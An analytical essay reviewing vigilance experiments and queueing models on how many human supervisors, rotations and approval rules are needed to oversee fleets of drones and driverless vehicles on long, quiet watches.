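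The two fleets would then need help equally often on average. But if jamming or a sudden storm affected every vehicle at once, the last one would wait three minutes for the operator's attention in a fleet of four and 99 minutes in a fleet of a hundred. So even if each vehicle needs help less often, adding vehicles makes such events much worse.

Crews already experience quiet periods when they fly one aircraft at a time. MIT News described drone operators who spent most of a shift of up to 12 hours watching and waiting. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, quotes a Predator pilot who said that 90 percent of the time was "sheer boredom."

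### Four hours with four vehicles

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) tested what people do during a long mission with very little work. Hart's thesis describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty-nine people aged 19 to 32 took part, but software failures left complete data for only 30. Close to half had military experience.

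Participants sat in a mock control room for four hours in groups of three, but each had a separate mission with four vehicles. The vehicles moved so slowly that crossing the map took almost an hour. There were four targets, two of which turned out to be hostile, and the software made one available at the start of each hour. It also prompted participants to review the schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. They could use the internet, read, eat, talk or look at their phones. Each received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card.

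The experimenters filmed everyone and classified every moment of the four hours. On average, participants gave the display their full attention for 34 percent of the time and watched it while doing something else, such as eating, for 22 percent. They did not look at it for the remaining 44 percent, about an hour and three-quarters. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. One participant slept for nearly half an hour even though two others were in the room.

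The mission's compulsory tasks took up 1.87 percent of the time, or four and a half minutes in four hours. Yet participants were busy with the software for 11.4 percent of the time, about 27 minutes, because they started extra searches and revised schedules unnecessarily. Hart took this as a sign that people find very low workloads uncomfortable and create work for themselves.

Participants who used the software more tended to find and destroy targets sooner, but their vehicles spent less time tracking the targets they had found. Each additional percentage point of busy time was associated with about 0.64 percentage points less tracking. The software tracked targets well when left alone, and new instructions seem to have interrupted it. These are correlations, so busier people may have differed in other ways. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about encouraging bored supervisors to intervene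 more to keep them awake.

Performance varied widely. More than a third of the 30 participants destroyed both hostile targets in the four-hour mission, while five destroyed neither. Hart compared these results with an earlier ten-minute version that kept people much busier. In that version, everyone destroyed at least one of the five hostile targets, but nobody destroyed them all. She concluded that low workload produces both the best and the worst performance. The comparison is loose, since people in the long mission had far more time for each target, but a commander should worry about the five who destroyed neither target, however good the average was.

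Cummings and colleagues report that reaction times to the system's prompts generally decreased during the session, even as attention declined. Practice may explain the faster reactions. Quick answers to prompts therefore do not show that a supervisor is still watching for problems that produce no prompt.

### What separated the best performers

Hart ranked participants by how quickly they found and destroyed targets, on a scale from 0 (best) to 8 (worst), and looked closely at the top eight.

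| Rank | Score | Full attention | Divided attention | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.51 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7 | 0.51 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 41% | 23% | 36% |

The winner, a 19-year-old student, hardly spoke and kept her attention on the mission for three hours out of four. The runner-up did almost as well, although he spent about two hours arguing about politics with another participant. He looked back at his display about 42 times an hour. The other participant tended to look at her own laptop whenever he checked his mission, and she did not make the top eight.

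The top eight were distracted 41 percent of the time on average, barely less than the whole group, so total distraction does not explain their success. Hart concluded, as did Cummings and colleagues, that people can manage boredom by switching their attention back to the task often enough. The runner-up's behavior fits that conclusion, but Hart chose him for close study because he had done well. To show that switching causes good performance, she would have needed to count the switches of all 30 participants, including those who did badly.

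Full attention probably still helped. Across the whole group, it was weakly correlated with performance (0.37), though the correlation fell just short of statistical significance. People who did worst at destroying hostile targets were distracted 56 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those who did best.

Switching also works only if problems last until the operator's next look. Forty-two looks an hour is one every 86 seconds. A target that stays on the map for many minutes will still be there, but brief, evenly spaced looks would catch only about a quarter of events lasting 20 seconds. The runner-up's method might suit someone approving schedules, but it would be dangerous for someone watching live video for a person crossing a gap between two buildings.

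Six of the eight had military experience, and six seldom played video games. Across all 30 participants, regular gamers were slower to destroy hostile targets or destroyed fewer. Hart suggested that this was because they were used to constant stimulation. The study compared many characteristics among few people, so these patterns are better tested in another experiment than used to select operators.

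### Alerts instead of relief

Switching attention may help, so Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried using chimes to prompt it. Nine MIT students each supervised four vehicles in the same simulator for two four-hour sessions on different days. They heard chimes through wireless headphones in one session and none in the other. The number of chimes rose and fell in a regular cycle modelled on the runner-up's behaviour in the earlier experiment.

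The chimes did not significantly affect performance, though scores were slightly lower with them. They also did not change how the students divided their attention. Some students said the chimes confused them, because they could not see why the system was alerting them when they were already attentive.

The chimes had little distraction to correct, because the students were distracted for only 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in the earlier experiment. They gave the display their full attention for 64 percent of the time. Mkrtchyan and colleagues noted that this group scored low on a questionnaire about how easily people get bored. The students also earned more than the earlier group, could not make phone calls and had to wear headphones. Whatever the reason, distraction differed so much between two groups using the same simulator that neither figure reliably predicts how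 distracted a military crew would be.

One student, the most distracted of the nine, paid more attention when the chimes came more often. His results hardly support alerts, because he scored lower with the chimes than without them. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggested that alerts may help people like him because he scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without. He rose above the average only because the others' scores dropped further than his did. The session with chimes was also his first, so he had less practice.

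Mkrtchyan and colleagues also misdescribe the earlier runner-up, whose strategy inspired the chimes. They report that this person was distracted for 45 percent of the time and fully attentive for 37 percent. Hart's thesis gives 37 percent distracted and 45 percent fully attentive, and her text agrees with her table. The runner-up therefore watched more than the designers of the chimes seem to have thought.

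A better alert would respond to the operator, for example by sounding only after several minutes without any sign of attention, such as use of the display. Mkrtchyan and colleagues proposed studying alerts tied to the operator's behaviour or the mission's tasks, and testing them on people who have trouble staying attentive.

### Extra tasks instead of relief

The three prompting schedules in the four-hour experiment were also a small test of added work. Compulsory tasks took up 2.41 percent of the time of people prompted every 10 minutes, compared with 1.58 percent for those prompted every 30 minutes. Their total busy time did not differ reliably, because everyone added so much voluntary work. The more frequent prompts required only about two extra minutes of work over four hours, which is too little to show how a substantial second task would affect operators.

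In a U.S. Army test reported in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), 22 soldiers monitored a map in a drone simulator, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when a hostile symbol appeared. The task involved only one drone, but it resembles part of a multi-vehicle supervisor's job. The soldiers worked for two hours with four events a minute and two hours with 19, with a 15-minute break between. Some started with the slower rate and others with the faster one.

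In the first session, accuracy at the slower pace was about 92 percent for the first 15 minutes, 88 percent for the next 15 and roughly 80 percent after that. At the faster pace it averaged 91 percent and did not decline significantly. Kelley and colleagues concluded that too little work caused the decline. Their second session weakens that conclusion, because accuracy then fell significantly at the faster pace too. So does the first session's combined analysis of both paces, which found no significant effect. The experiment does support the claim that performance can suffer within half an hour in soldiers who had slept at least six hours the night before.

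In the second session, one group of soldiers also had to keep the drone's camera on a target by hand. Another group had two five-minute exposures to bright blue-green light, and a third had neither. The pandemic had cut the number of participants, leaving two groups of five and one of ten. Kelley and colleagues rightly called the comparison inconclusive, since only a very large benefit would have been visible in groups that small.

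Extra work may help more when it is part of the main task. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes two earlier experiments by overlapping research teams. In the first, people watched for threat warnings during a half-hour drone simulation and got worse at detecting them over time. In the second, people could destroy a threat with the mouse once they detected it, and their detection did not decline. Supervisors may therefore stay alert longer if they act on what they find instead of only reporting it. However, half an hour is much too short to show how long the effect would last, and a quiet mission offers few threats to act on.

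None of these experiments compared supervisors who had breaks with supervisors who did not. In Hart's experiment, the administrator paused the simulation whenever someone went to the restroom and told them when they returned that nothing had happened. So participants never had to catch up with vehicles that had moved while they were away, which would be the main difficulty of a real handover when one operator supervises many vehicles.

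Kelley and colleagues gave everyone the same 15-minute break, so they could not measure its effect directly. But their records could show whether soldiers who did the slower task after two busy hours and the break started it as accurately as soldiers who did it first. If so, 15 minutes would seem to be enough to recover from two hours' work, but they published no such comparison. They suggested switching tasks at set intervals, a form of rotation, as an idea for future research.

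### Two hours of checking what the automation recommends

Supervisors may have to check a machine's judgement as well as stay awake. Wohleber et al. tested this with 131 psychology students, who each supervised four simulated drones for two hours after about an hour's training. The students had to attend to something about twice a minute, far more often than in the MIT experiments. They still rated the workload as fairly low (about 36 out of 100).

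The drones sent back images for two main tasks. In one, students counted green diamonds among other symbols. In the other, before authorizing a strike, they decided whether software had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in shape. In both tasks the software recommended an answer, which students had to confirm or change within 30 seconds for the diamonds and 20 seconds for the tanks. Its recommendations were right 87 percent of the time for half of the students and 60 percent of the time for the others.

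The table shows how accuracy changed from the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. A change of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Minutes | Diamonds, 87% reliable | Diamonds, 60% reliable | Tanks, 87% reliable | Tanks, 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.49* | −0.95* | −0.79* | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | +0.37* | −0.28 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
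| 45–60 | −0.81* | −1.05* | −0.09 | −0.62* |
| 60–75 | −0.07 | −0.40* | −0.47* | −0.53* |
| 75–90 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −1.02* | −1.04* |
| 90–105 | +0.18 | −0.39* | −0.37 | −1.99* |
| 105–120 | +0.28* | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

Wohleber et al. concluded that vigilance declined on the tank task, especially with the less reliable software. The decline began after about 45 minutes, later than in most laboratory tasks. After that point, students also let more images expire unopened. Accuracy recovered completely in the last 15 minutes. The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, so they may have made a final effort, much as Bergum and Lehr's trainees did when they knew the time.

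The pattern is too irregular to be fatigue alone. Both groups got worse at counting diamonds in the second and fourth quarter-hours and better in the third. Both groups' scores on the tanks also dropped by the same amount between 75 and 90 minutes. If everyone saw the same images in the same order, some quarter-hours may have contained harder ones. Each quarter-hour had only seven to nine images of each kind, so one or two difficult images could lower the average considerably. The software's reliability also varied a little from one quarter-hour to the next. Showing each student the images in a different order would have separated these effects from the effect of time.

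On the tank task, students agreed with the software's recommendations less and less, even when it was right 87 percent of the time. By the end they relied on it too little. Wohleber et al. had expected the opposite, that tired students would accept more recommendations to save effort, as learned carelessness would also predict. Wohleber et al. suggested that judging the software's advice was one more task, which tired students dropped.

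The experiment measured reliance by how often students chose the recommended answer, so the result may have another explanation. A student who becomes worse at telling the tanks apart will disagree more often with software that is right, even without deciding to distrust it. Recording whether students looked at the recommendation before answering would help to distinguish these explanations.

Too much work can cause similar problems. In an earlier experiment (summarized by Wohleber et al.), Lin and colleagues gave operators a very heavy workload on the same simulator. Overloaded operators were less accurate, neglected more images and used the automation less. A supervisor who ignores good advice from the automation may be overloaded or may have been on watch too long. Relief would help in the second case, but not in the first if the next operator inherited the same workload.

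### Sharing a fleet between operators

Large missions may need several supervisors, each with several vehicles. In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci (2013) ask whether such a team achieves as much as its members would separately. The answer depends partly on whether the operators divide the vehicles or share responsibility for all of them.

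Queueing theory gives a rough idea of what sharing could gain. Suppose requests arrive at random and vary in length, and *s* is the average time an operator needs to deal with one. If each operator is busy for a proportion *ρ* of the time, the average wait before someone starts on a request is

$$W_{\text{separate}} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s \qquad\qquad W_{\text{shared}} = \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}\,s$$

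With separate fleets, a request may wait behind another while the second operator sits idle. With a shared fleet, whoever is free takes it. If requests take 30 seconds on average, the waits are:

| Share of time each operator is busy | Separate fleets | Shared fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 4 seconds | less than 1 second |
| 50% | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 90% | 270 seconds | 128 seconds |

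Sharing saves the most time when both operators are busy. When each is busy 70 percent of the time, sharing could let someone open a photograph that would otherwise expire first. At 11 percent, about the level in the four-hour experiment, requests hardly wait with or without sharing, so it barely speeds up a crew on a quiet watch.

The formula leaves out the time operators spend coordinating. Operators who share vehicles have to agree on who takes each request and learn what the other has already told the vehicle to do. At a workload that would otherwise keep each operator busy 70 percent of the time, the shared fleet would lose its advantage in waiting time if coordination made every request take 17 percent longer, which is only about five extra seconds on a 30-second request.

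On a quiet watch, sharing a fleet matters more for what the operators notice without a prompt. If both watch every vehicle, either may catch a problem the other misses, but each may also check less because the other is there, as people did in Cymek's experiments. Separate fleets make it clear who is responsible, but then no second operator checks each vehicle. As a compromise, each vehicle could have one responsible operator, with the other taking its requests when the first is busy. The second operator would still need to know enough about the vehicle to step in, so some of the coordination work of sharing would remain.

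### From demonstrations to long watches

Well before these experiments, a U.S. Department of Defense planning document called for research on when one pilot should be allowed to control several aircraft. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, reviewed existing studies in response. More than a decade after the Pentagon's request, Wohleber et al. still gave the absence of multi-vehicle systems in service as a reason for using a simulator.

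Demonstrations have since involved much larger fleets. In field exercises under OFFSET, a programme of the U.S. defence research agency DARPA, one commander handled a swarm of more than 100 vehicles. This is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm during an exercise, when everyone expects something to happen, but weak evidence that one person can keep watch over it through an uneventful night.

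The number of vehicles per operator is also a poor measure of the operator's workload. Hart's participants and the students tested by Wohleber et al. all supervised four vehicles, but Hart's participants had a schedule to review every 10 to 30 minutes, while the students had something to deal with every 30 seconds. To judge whether a ratio is safe for a long watch, a navy or air force would also need to know how often each vehicle needs help, how quickly the operator must respond, and how many vehicles are likely to fail together.

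## What rotation and pairing would require in one-to-many control

Rotation and pairing increase the number of people needed for each supervisor position, regardless of how many vehicles it controls. Suppose a unit has four watch sections, so four people can staff one position around the clock without relief during a watch. If operators alternate every half-hour, each section needs two people and the position needs eight. If two people must always be watching and each alternates with a relief, the position needs sixteen.

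The table shows these totals divided by the number of vehicles per seat, using illustrative fleet sizes. It also includes a schedule that needs fewer staff, in which one relief operator covers ten-minute breaks at three seats.

| Arrangement | People per seat | Per vehicle, 4 vehicles | Per vehicle, 20 vehicles | Per vehicle, 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, no relief | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
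| One operator, ten-minute breaks | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| One operator, half-hour alternation | 8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Two always watching, half-hour alternation | 16 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

A single-vehicle seat without relief also takes four people per vehicle, so full protection eliminates the labour saving at four vehicles per seat. At 20 vehicles per seat, it reduces the saving from 95 percent to 80 percent.

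That comparison is between protected supervisors and unprotected crews. If commanders gave single-vehicle crews the same protection, each vehicle would need 16 people, and one-to-many control would save the same proportion of staff as before. But few crews have that protection today, so a planner who adds it to a new system will see it as an extra staffing requirement.

### What relief does to a planned saving

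The U.S. Air Force projected that 50 continuous Reaper patrols would require 570 pilots, including 70 for aircraft in transit (Deptula, 2009, *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*). If each ground station handled two patrols and one aircraft in transit, it projected that 250 pilots would be enough, 56 percent fewer.

Ten-minute breaks would raise the number of pilots needed from 250 to about 333 and reduce the saving to 42 percent. If pilots alternated every half hour, the Air Force would need 500 and save only 12 percent. If two pilots always had to watch and both had reliefs, it would need 1,000, far more than the 570 it started with.

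The projection's most automated option needs 150 pilots, 25 of whom would monitor 25 automated patrols. Deptula puts the saving in pilots at 64 percent, but his totals imply 74. At ten pilots per continuously staffed seat, the 25 monitors could fill two and a half seats, so each seat would cover ten patrols. Giving only the monitors full protection would add 75 pilots and still leave a saving of 61 percent. Relief leaves most of the saving intact when software does nearly all the work, but uses up most of it at two patrols per seat.

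These figures include only pilots. *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control* (Tvaryanas, 2006) describes a Predator station at which one pilot and four sensor operators controlled four aircraft. Four ordinary two-person crews would require eight people, so the station needed three fewer. Testers thought fast-changing missions might require a second pilot, which would reduce the saving to two people.

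Staffing plans can also leave out work. In 2014 GAO found that the Air Force's 2008 crew ratio for some drone units did not account for all their tasks, and officials considered the ratio too low. A unit that relieves operators frequently also has to include handover time in its staffing plan.

### Handing over a whole fleet

Suppose a briefing takes two minutes for the general situation plus 15 seconds for each vehicle. The table applies these assumed times to two operators who alternate every half-hour.

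| Vehicles | Length of briefing | Share of the half-hour spell | Rest left for the incoming operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 minutes | 10% | 27 minutes |
| 20 | 7 minutes | 23% | 23 minutes |
| 100 | 27 minutes | 90% | 3 minutes |

With 100 vehicles, the incoming operator would have to return after three minutes' rest. The outgoing operator would be describing vehicles for nearly the whole spell while also trying to supervise them.

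Actual shift changes seem to take much longer than this. Machuca (2012), in *Streamlining the Change-Over Protocol for the RPA Mission Intelligence Coordinator*, cites an analysis in which they took 8 to 20 percent of mission time with one aircraft, and might take up to 40 percent if a crew controlled four. Elsewhere he cites the same analysis as giving up to 10 percent of a pilot's time for one aircraft, so the range is uncertain. If these percentages apply to an eight-hour shift, changes would take 38 minutes at 8 percent and more than three hours at 40 percent.

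An operator returning from a half-hour break should need less briefing than a new shift, which has to learn the whole mission. In the Air Force procedure that Machuca describes, the incoming crew attends a general briefing about 30 minutes before the change. Each member then gets an individual briefing from the person they are replacing, and the new crew agrees how to divide its work. An alternating pair could skip most of this and discuss only what had changed.

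Machuca redesigned the briefing for the mission intelligence coordinator, who handles a drone crew's communications. He listed what the coordinator needed to know, removed most repetition, and moved much of the information into written reports, maps and a diagram of the aircraft. The incoming coordinator could study these alone, leaving less to discuss face to face. In a computer simulation the new procedure took about a third as long as the old one.

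The same reduction would cut the illustrative briefing for 100 vehicles from 27 minutes to nine. However, Machuca based the simulated times on experts' estimates and did not test whether coordinators understood the situation equally well afterwards, so a shorter briefing may leave the new operator with more to discover on watch.

### Shorter briefings, overlap and staggered relief

Operators could brief by exception, discussing only vehicles that are in difficulty or doing something unusual. If five of 100 vehicles qualified, the briefing would take just over three minutes. But it would omit any problem that neither the outgoing operator nor the software had noticed, so the new operator would start the watch unaware of it too.

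The new operator could check a random sample of the vehicles reported as normal, say ten of the remaining 95. If only one of the 95 has a hidden fault, the sample has about an 11 percent chance of including it. If a software error affects 20, the chance of including at least one is about 92 percent. Sampling is therefore useful for detecting a widespread fault but would usually miss a single faulty vehicle. Even if the sample includes a faulty vehicle, the operator may not recognize the fault.

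Overlap gives the new operator time to watch before taking control. Tvaryanas reports a 1959 air traffic control experiment by Kidd and Kinkade, in which controllers performed much worse during their first five minutes in charge. Working in parallel with the outgoing controller beforehand, or watching and listening to the traffic, reduced this drop in performance by about half.

If the same five-minute loss followed every relief, it would affect a sixth of the time under half-hour rotation and a twelfth under hourly rotation. Five minutes of overlap would shorten each half-hour rest to 25 minutes. Kidd and Kinkade's result does not show how much overlap an operator needs for 20 or 100 vehicles.

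In a study that Tvaryanas summarizes, Army drone operators similarly preferred longer rotations because they felt better informed about the tactical situation. Yet in the same study, crews detected and recognized targets less well at night on flights of eight to ten hours, with no such change on three-hour flights. Operators' preference for continuity is therefore a poor guide to how long they should watch, though it is a reason to improve handovers.

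If two supervisors stagger their relief, the one who stays has to keep watching while helping the newcomer, and may pass on a mistaken account of events. A supervisor working alone could instead transfer the fleet in groups. Under the illustrative briefing times, five groups of 20 would take 35 minutes, eight more than transferring all the vehicles at once, because each group needs its own introduction. Until the last group was transferred, both operators would also have to know who controlled which vehicles.

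Transfers can also help outside scheduled relief. Tvaryanas proposed passing a vehicle that needs sustained attention to an on-call operator so the supervisor can continue with the others. *Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications* describes a study of manual and assisted methods for such temporary transfers. Handing over one vehicle takes far less briefing than handing over a fleet, but it relieves overload rather than boredom.

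### One lapse and many vehicles

Suppose each operator is inattentive 10 percent of the time. One operator supervising ten vehicles then leaves all ten unwatched at once 10 percent of the time. With a separate operator for each vehicle and independent lapses, the probability that all ten are unwatched at any given moment is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰.

| Arrangement for ten vehicles | Average number unwatched | Chance that any is unwatched | Chance that all are unwatched |
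|---|---|---|---|
| Ten operators, one vehicle each | 1 | 65% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One supervisor | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Two supervisors, independent lapses | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| Two supervisors, correlation of 0.5 | 0.55 | 5.5% | 5.5% |

On average, one vehicle is unwatched whether ten people share the work or one person does it all, so if vehicles get into trouble one at a time, both arrangements miss the same number of problems. But if jamming or an attack threatens the whole fleet, a lapse by the single supervisor leaves nobody to respond for any vehicle.

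The calculation overstates what a single supervisor can monitor because it assumes that an attentive person watches all ten vehicles at once. A supervisor who can examine only one vehicle at a time, and divides attention equally, would leave each one unexamined 91 percent of the time. The supervisor depends on software to decide which vehicle to examine.

Nuclear safety analysts also have to estimate how often two human errors occur together. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) explains a widely used method that assigns one of five levels of dependence. At "high" dependence, a person who would normally fail with probability *k* fails with probability (1 + *k*)/2 if the preceding action failed. If *k* is 10 percent, both actions fail 5.5 percent of the time, the same rate as with a correlation of 0.5. "Low" dependence gives about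 1.5 percent and "moderate" about 2.3 percent.

That agreement does not confirm the 5.5 percent, because the two formulas are equivalent here and the method's levels have no documented basis. Yang and Park estimated dependence from students' errors on a nuclear plant simulator and got values from 20 to 100 percent, but each estimate rested on only one or two joint failures. The estimates also concerned successive actions by one person, so they cannot provide a figure for two supervisors.

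### Why two supervisors may miss the same problem

Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, argue that errors become linked mainly when people share a mistaken view of a situation, which is likely when their diagnoses rest on the same indications. A momentary slip by someone who understands the situation does not make the next error more likely.

A supervisor of 100 vehicles cannot examine detailed data from all of them, so the display has to summarize. Suppose it shows a green symbol for each vehicle that the software judges healthy. If the software judges a faulty vehicle healthy, paired supervisors will both see green, however alert they are. If the software also plans the vehicle's movements, the same fault could both send the vehicle the wrong way and suppress the warning.

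A second supervisor cannot catch problems that the shared display hides. If the display hides 5 percent of problems and one supervisor misses 10 percent of the rest, that person misses 14.5 percent in all. Two people with independent lapses would miss about 6 percent, and adding more people at the same display could not bring the figure below 5 percent.

New information can lead people to correct a mistake they share. Whaley and Kelly list an alarm, a change of shift and a restroom break among the events that can make someone reconsider. Relief might therefore improve judgement as well as attention, provided the outgoing operator reports the facts and not just an explanation of them. The second supervisor could also inspect raw video and position data from a changing sample of vehicles. This would reduce reliance on the summary, though one person could inspect only a small part of a large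 fleet.

### Seconds to intervene, and who may stop an action

A second opinion is useful only if it arrives in time. Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to check a vehicle, and a vehicle's problem becomes irreversible after 60 seconds. If ten vehicles raise alarms at once, two supervisors who divide them can check six in time. If both must check every vehicle, they can check only three, the same number one supervisor could check alone.

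Two people also need a rule for actions that the software proposes, such as a strike. Under a veto rule, the action goes ahead unless either person objects, while under joint approval it waits until both agree. If both people examine the proposal in time, the two rules give the same result, because one objection stops the action under either. If someone doesn't respond and nobody objects, the action goes ahead under a veto rule but waits under joint approval.

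Suppose each supervisor is inattentive and silent 10 percent of the time. When attentive, each rejects 80 percent of wrong proposals and 5 percent of right ones. Their judgements are independent, but their lapses may coincide.

| Rule | Wrong actions carried out | Right actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor must approve | 18.0% | 85.5% |
| Either of two may veto, independent lapses | 7.8% | 91.2% |
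| Either of two may veto, lapses correlated at 0.5 | 10.7% | 91.2% |
| Both must approve, independent lapses | 3.2% | 73.1% |
| Both must approve, lapses correlated at 0.5 | 3.4% | 77.2% |

Joint approval stops more wrong actions than the other rules, but it also blocks about a quarter of the right ones. It keeps working when both people lapse together, because a missing response blocks the action. If inattentive supervisors instead approve proposals without looking, this protection disappears and the results match those of the veto rule.

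Joint approval suits a weapon release when waiting is safer than acting on a mistake. Either supervisor should be able to stop a vehicle or call off an attack alone. The junior officer on the *Fitzgerald* recognized the need to slow down but could not order it. Some defensive actions cannot wait for two approvals, and for those a commander has to decide in advance whether a missing response counts as approval or refusal.

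### How many supervisors a fleet needs

The staffing calculations so far take the number of vehicles per seat as given. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) gives a way to estimate this number for automated cars joining a motorway, when a supervisor must respond immediately. The method assumes that requests arrive at random and that each supervisor handles one at a time. A planner chooses an acceptable risk that all supervisors will be busy, then adds supervisors until the estimated risk falls below that level.

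The standard queueing result for requests that cannot wait is Erlang's loss formula. With *k* supervisors, and *a* as the average number of requests that would be in progress if there were always someone free,

$$P(\text{all busy}) = \frac{a^k/k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k} a^i/i!}$$

Suppose each vehicle needs one minute of help every half-hour, and the planner accepts a 1 percent chance that nobody is free. The last column allows for four watch sections and half-hour alternation, but not for a second person handling each request.

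| Vehicles | Supervisors on duty | Vehicles per supervisor | People per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9 | 11 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 22 | 0.36 |

Larger pools are more efficient because random peaks in demand partly even out. Under these assumptions, a ratio of 20 vehicles per supervisor requires a pooled fleet of about 600. A small unit with the same ratio would often have nobody free when a vehicle needed help.

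Some vehicles need help more often. According to *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024), Cruise's driverless taxis averaged one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. At an assumed 20 miles an hour, that is one every 7.5 to 15 minutes. If each intervention took a minute, 100 vehicles would need 14 to 22 supervisors on duty instead of nine.

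The formula also leaves out the time an operator takes to understand an unfamiliar vehicle's situation. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) reports that the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67 percent once the model included waiting times. The largest delays came from operators losing track of the situation. A reduction that large would cut a predicted capacity of 12 vehicles per operator to four, the ratio at which full protection cancels the labour saving.

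### The case for scaling and the case against it

Advocates of scaling can argue that once software handles most events, the cost of each operator is spread over many vehicles. A large pool of operators can absorb random requests, give its members regular breaks and keep specialists ready for emergencies. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) supports this argument even when requests come in groups. Using data on New York taxis and Cruise's test cars, it estimates that a fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis needs no more remote operators than vehicles, and may need substantially fewer, even if requests arrive 500 at a time.

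Opponents can reply that the savings depend on most vehicles not needing help at the same time. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a United States in which automated systems do all the driving. A queueing theory estimate puts the number of remote drivers needed nationwide at 19,072. If 147,000 vehicles asked for help at once, only about one in eight could have a driver immediately. In military use, an enemy has good reason to cause this kind of emergency.

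The disagreement depends largely on how long a vehicle can operate safely without help. If all 100 vehicles in the earlier illustration need a minute's help at the same moment and nine supervisors are on duty, the last vehicle waits 11 minutes. Drones that can circle safely for 15 minutes could tolerate that delay. If each vehicle has only 60 seconds before the harm becomes irreversible, the supervisors can save only nine, even if every supervisor is rested and attentive.
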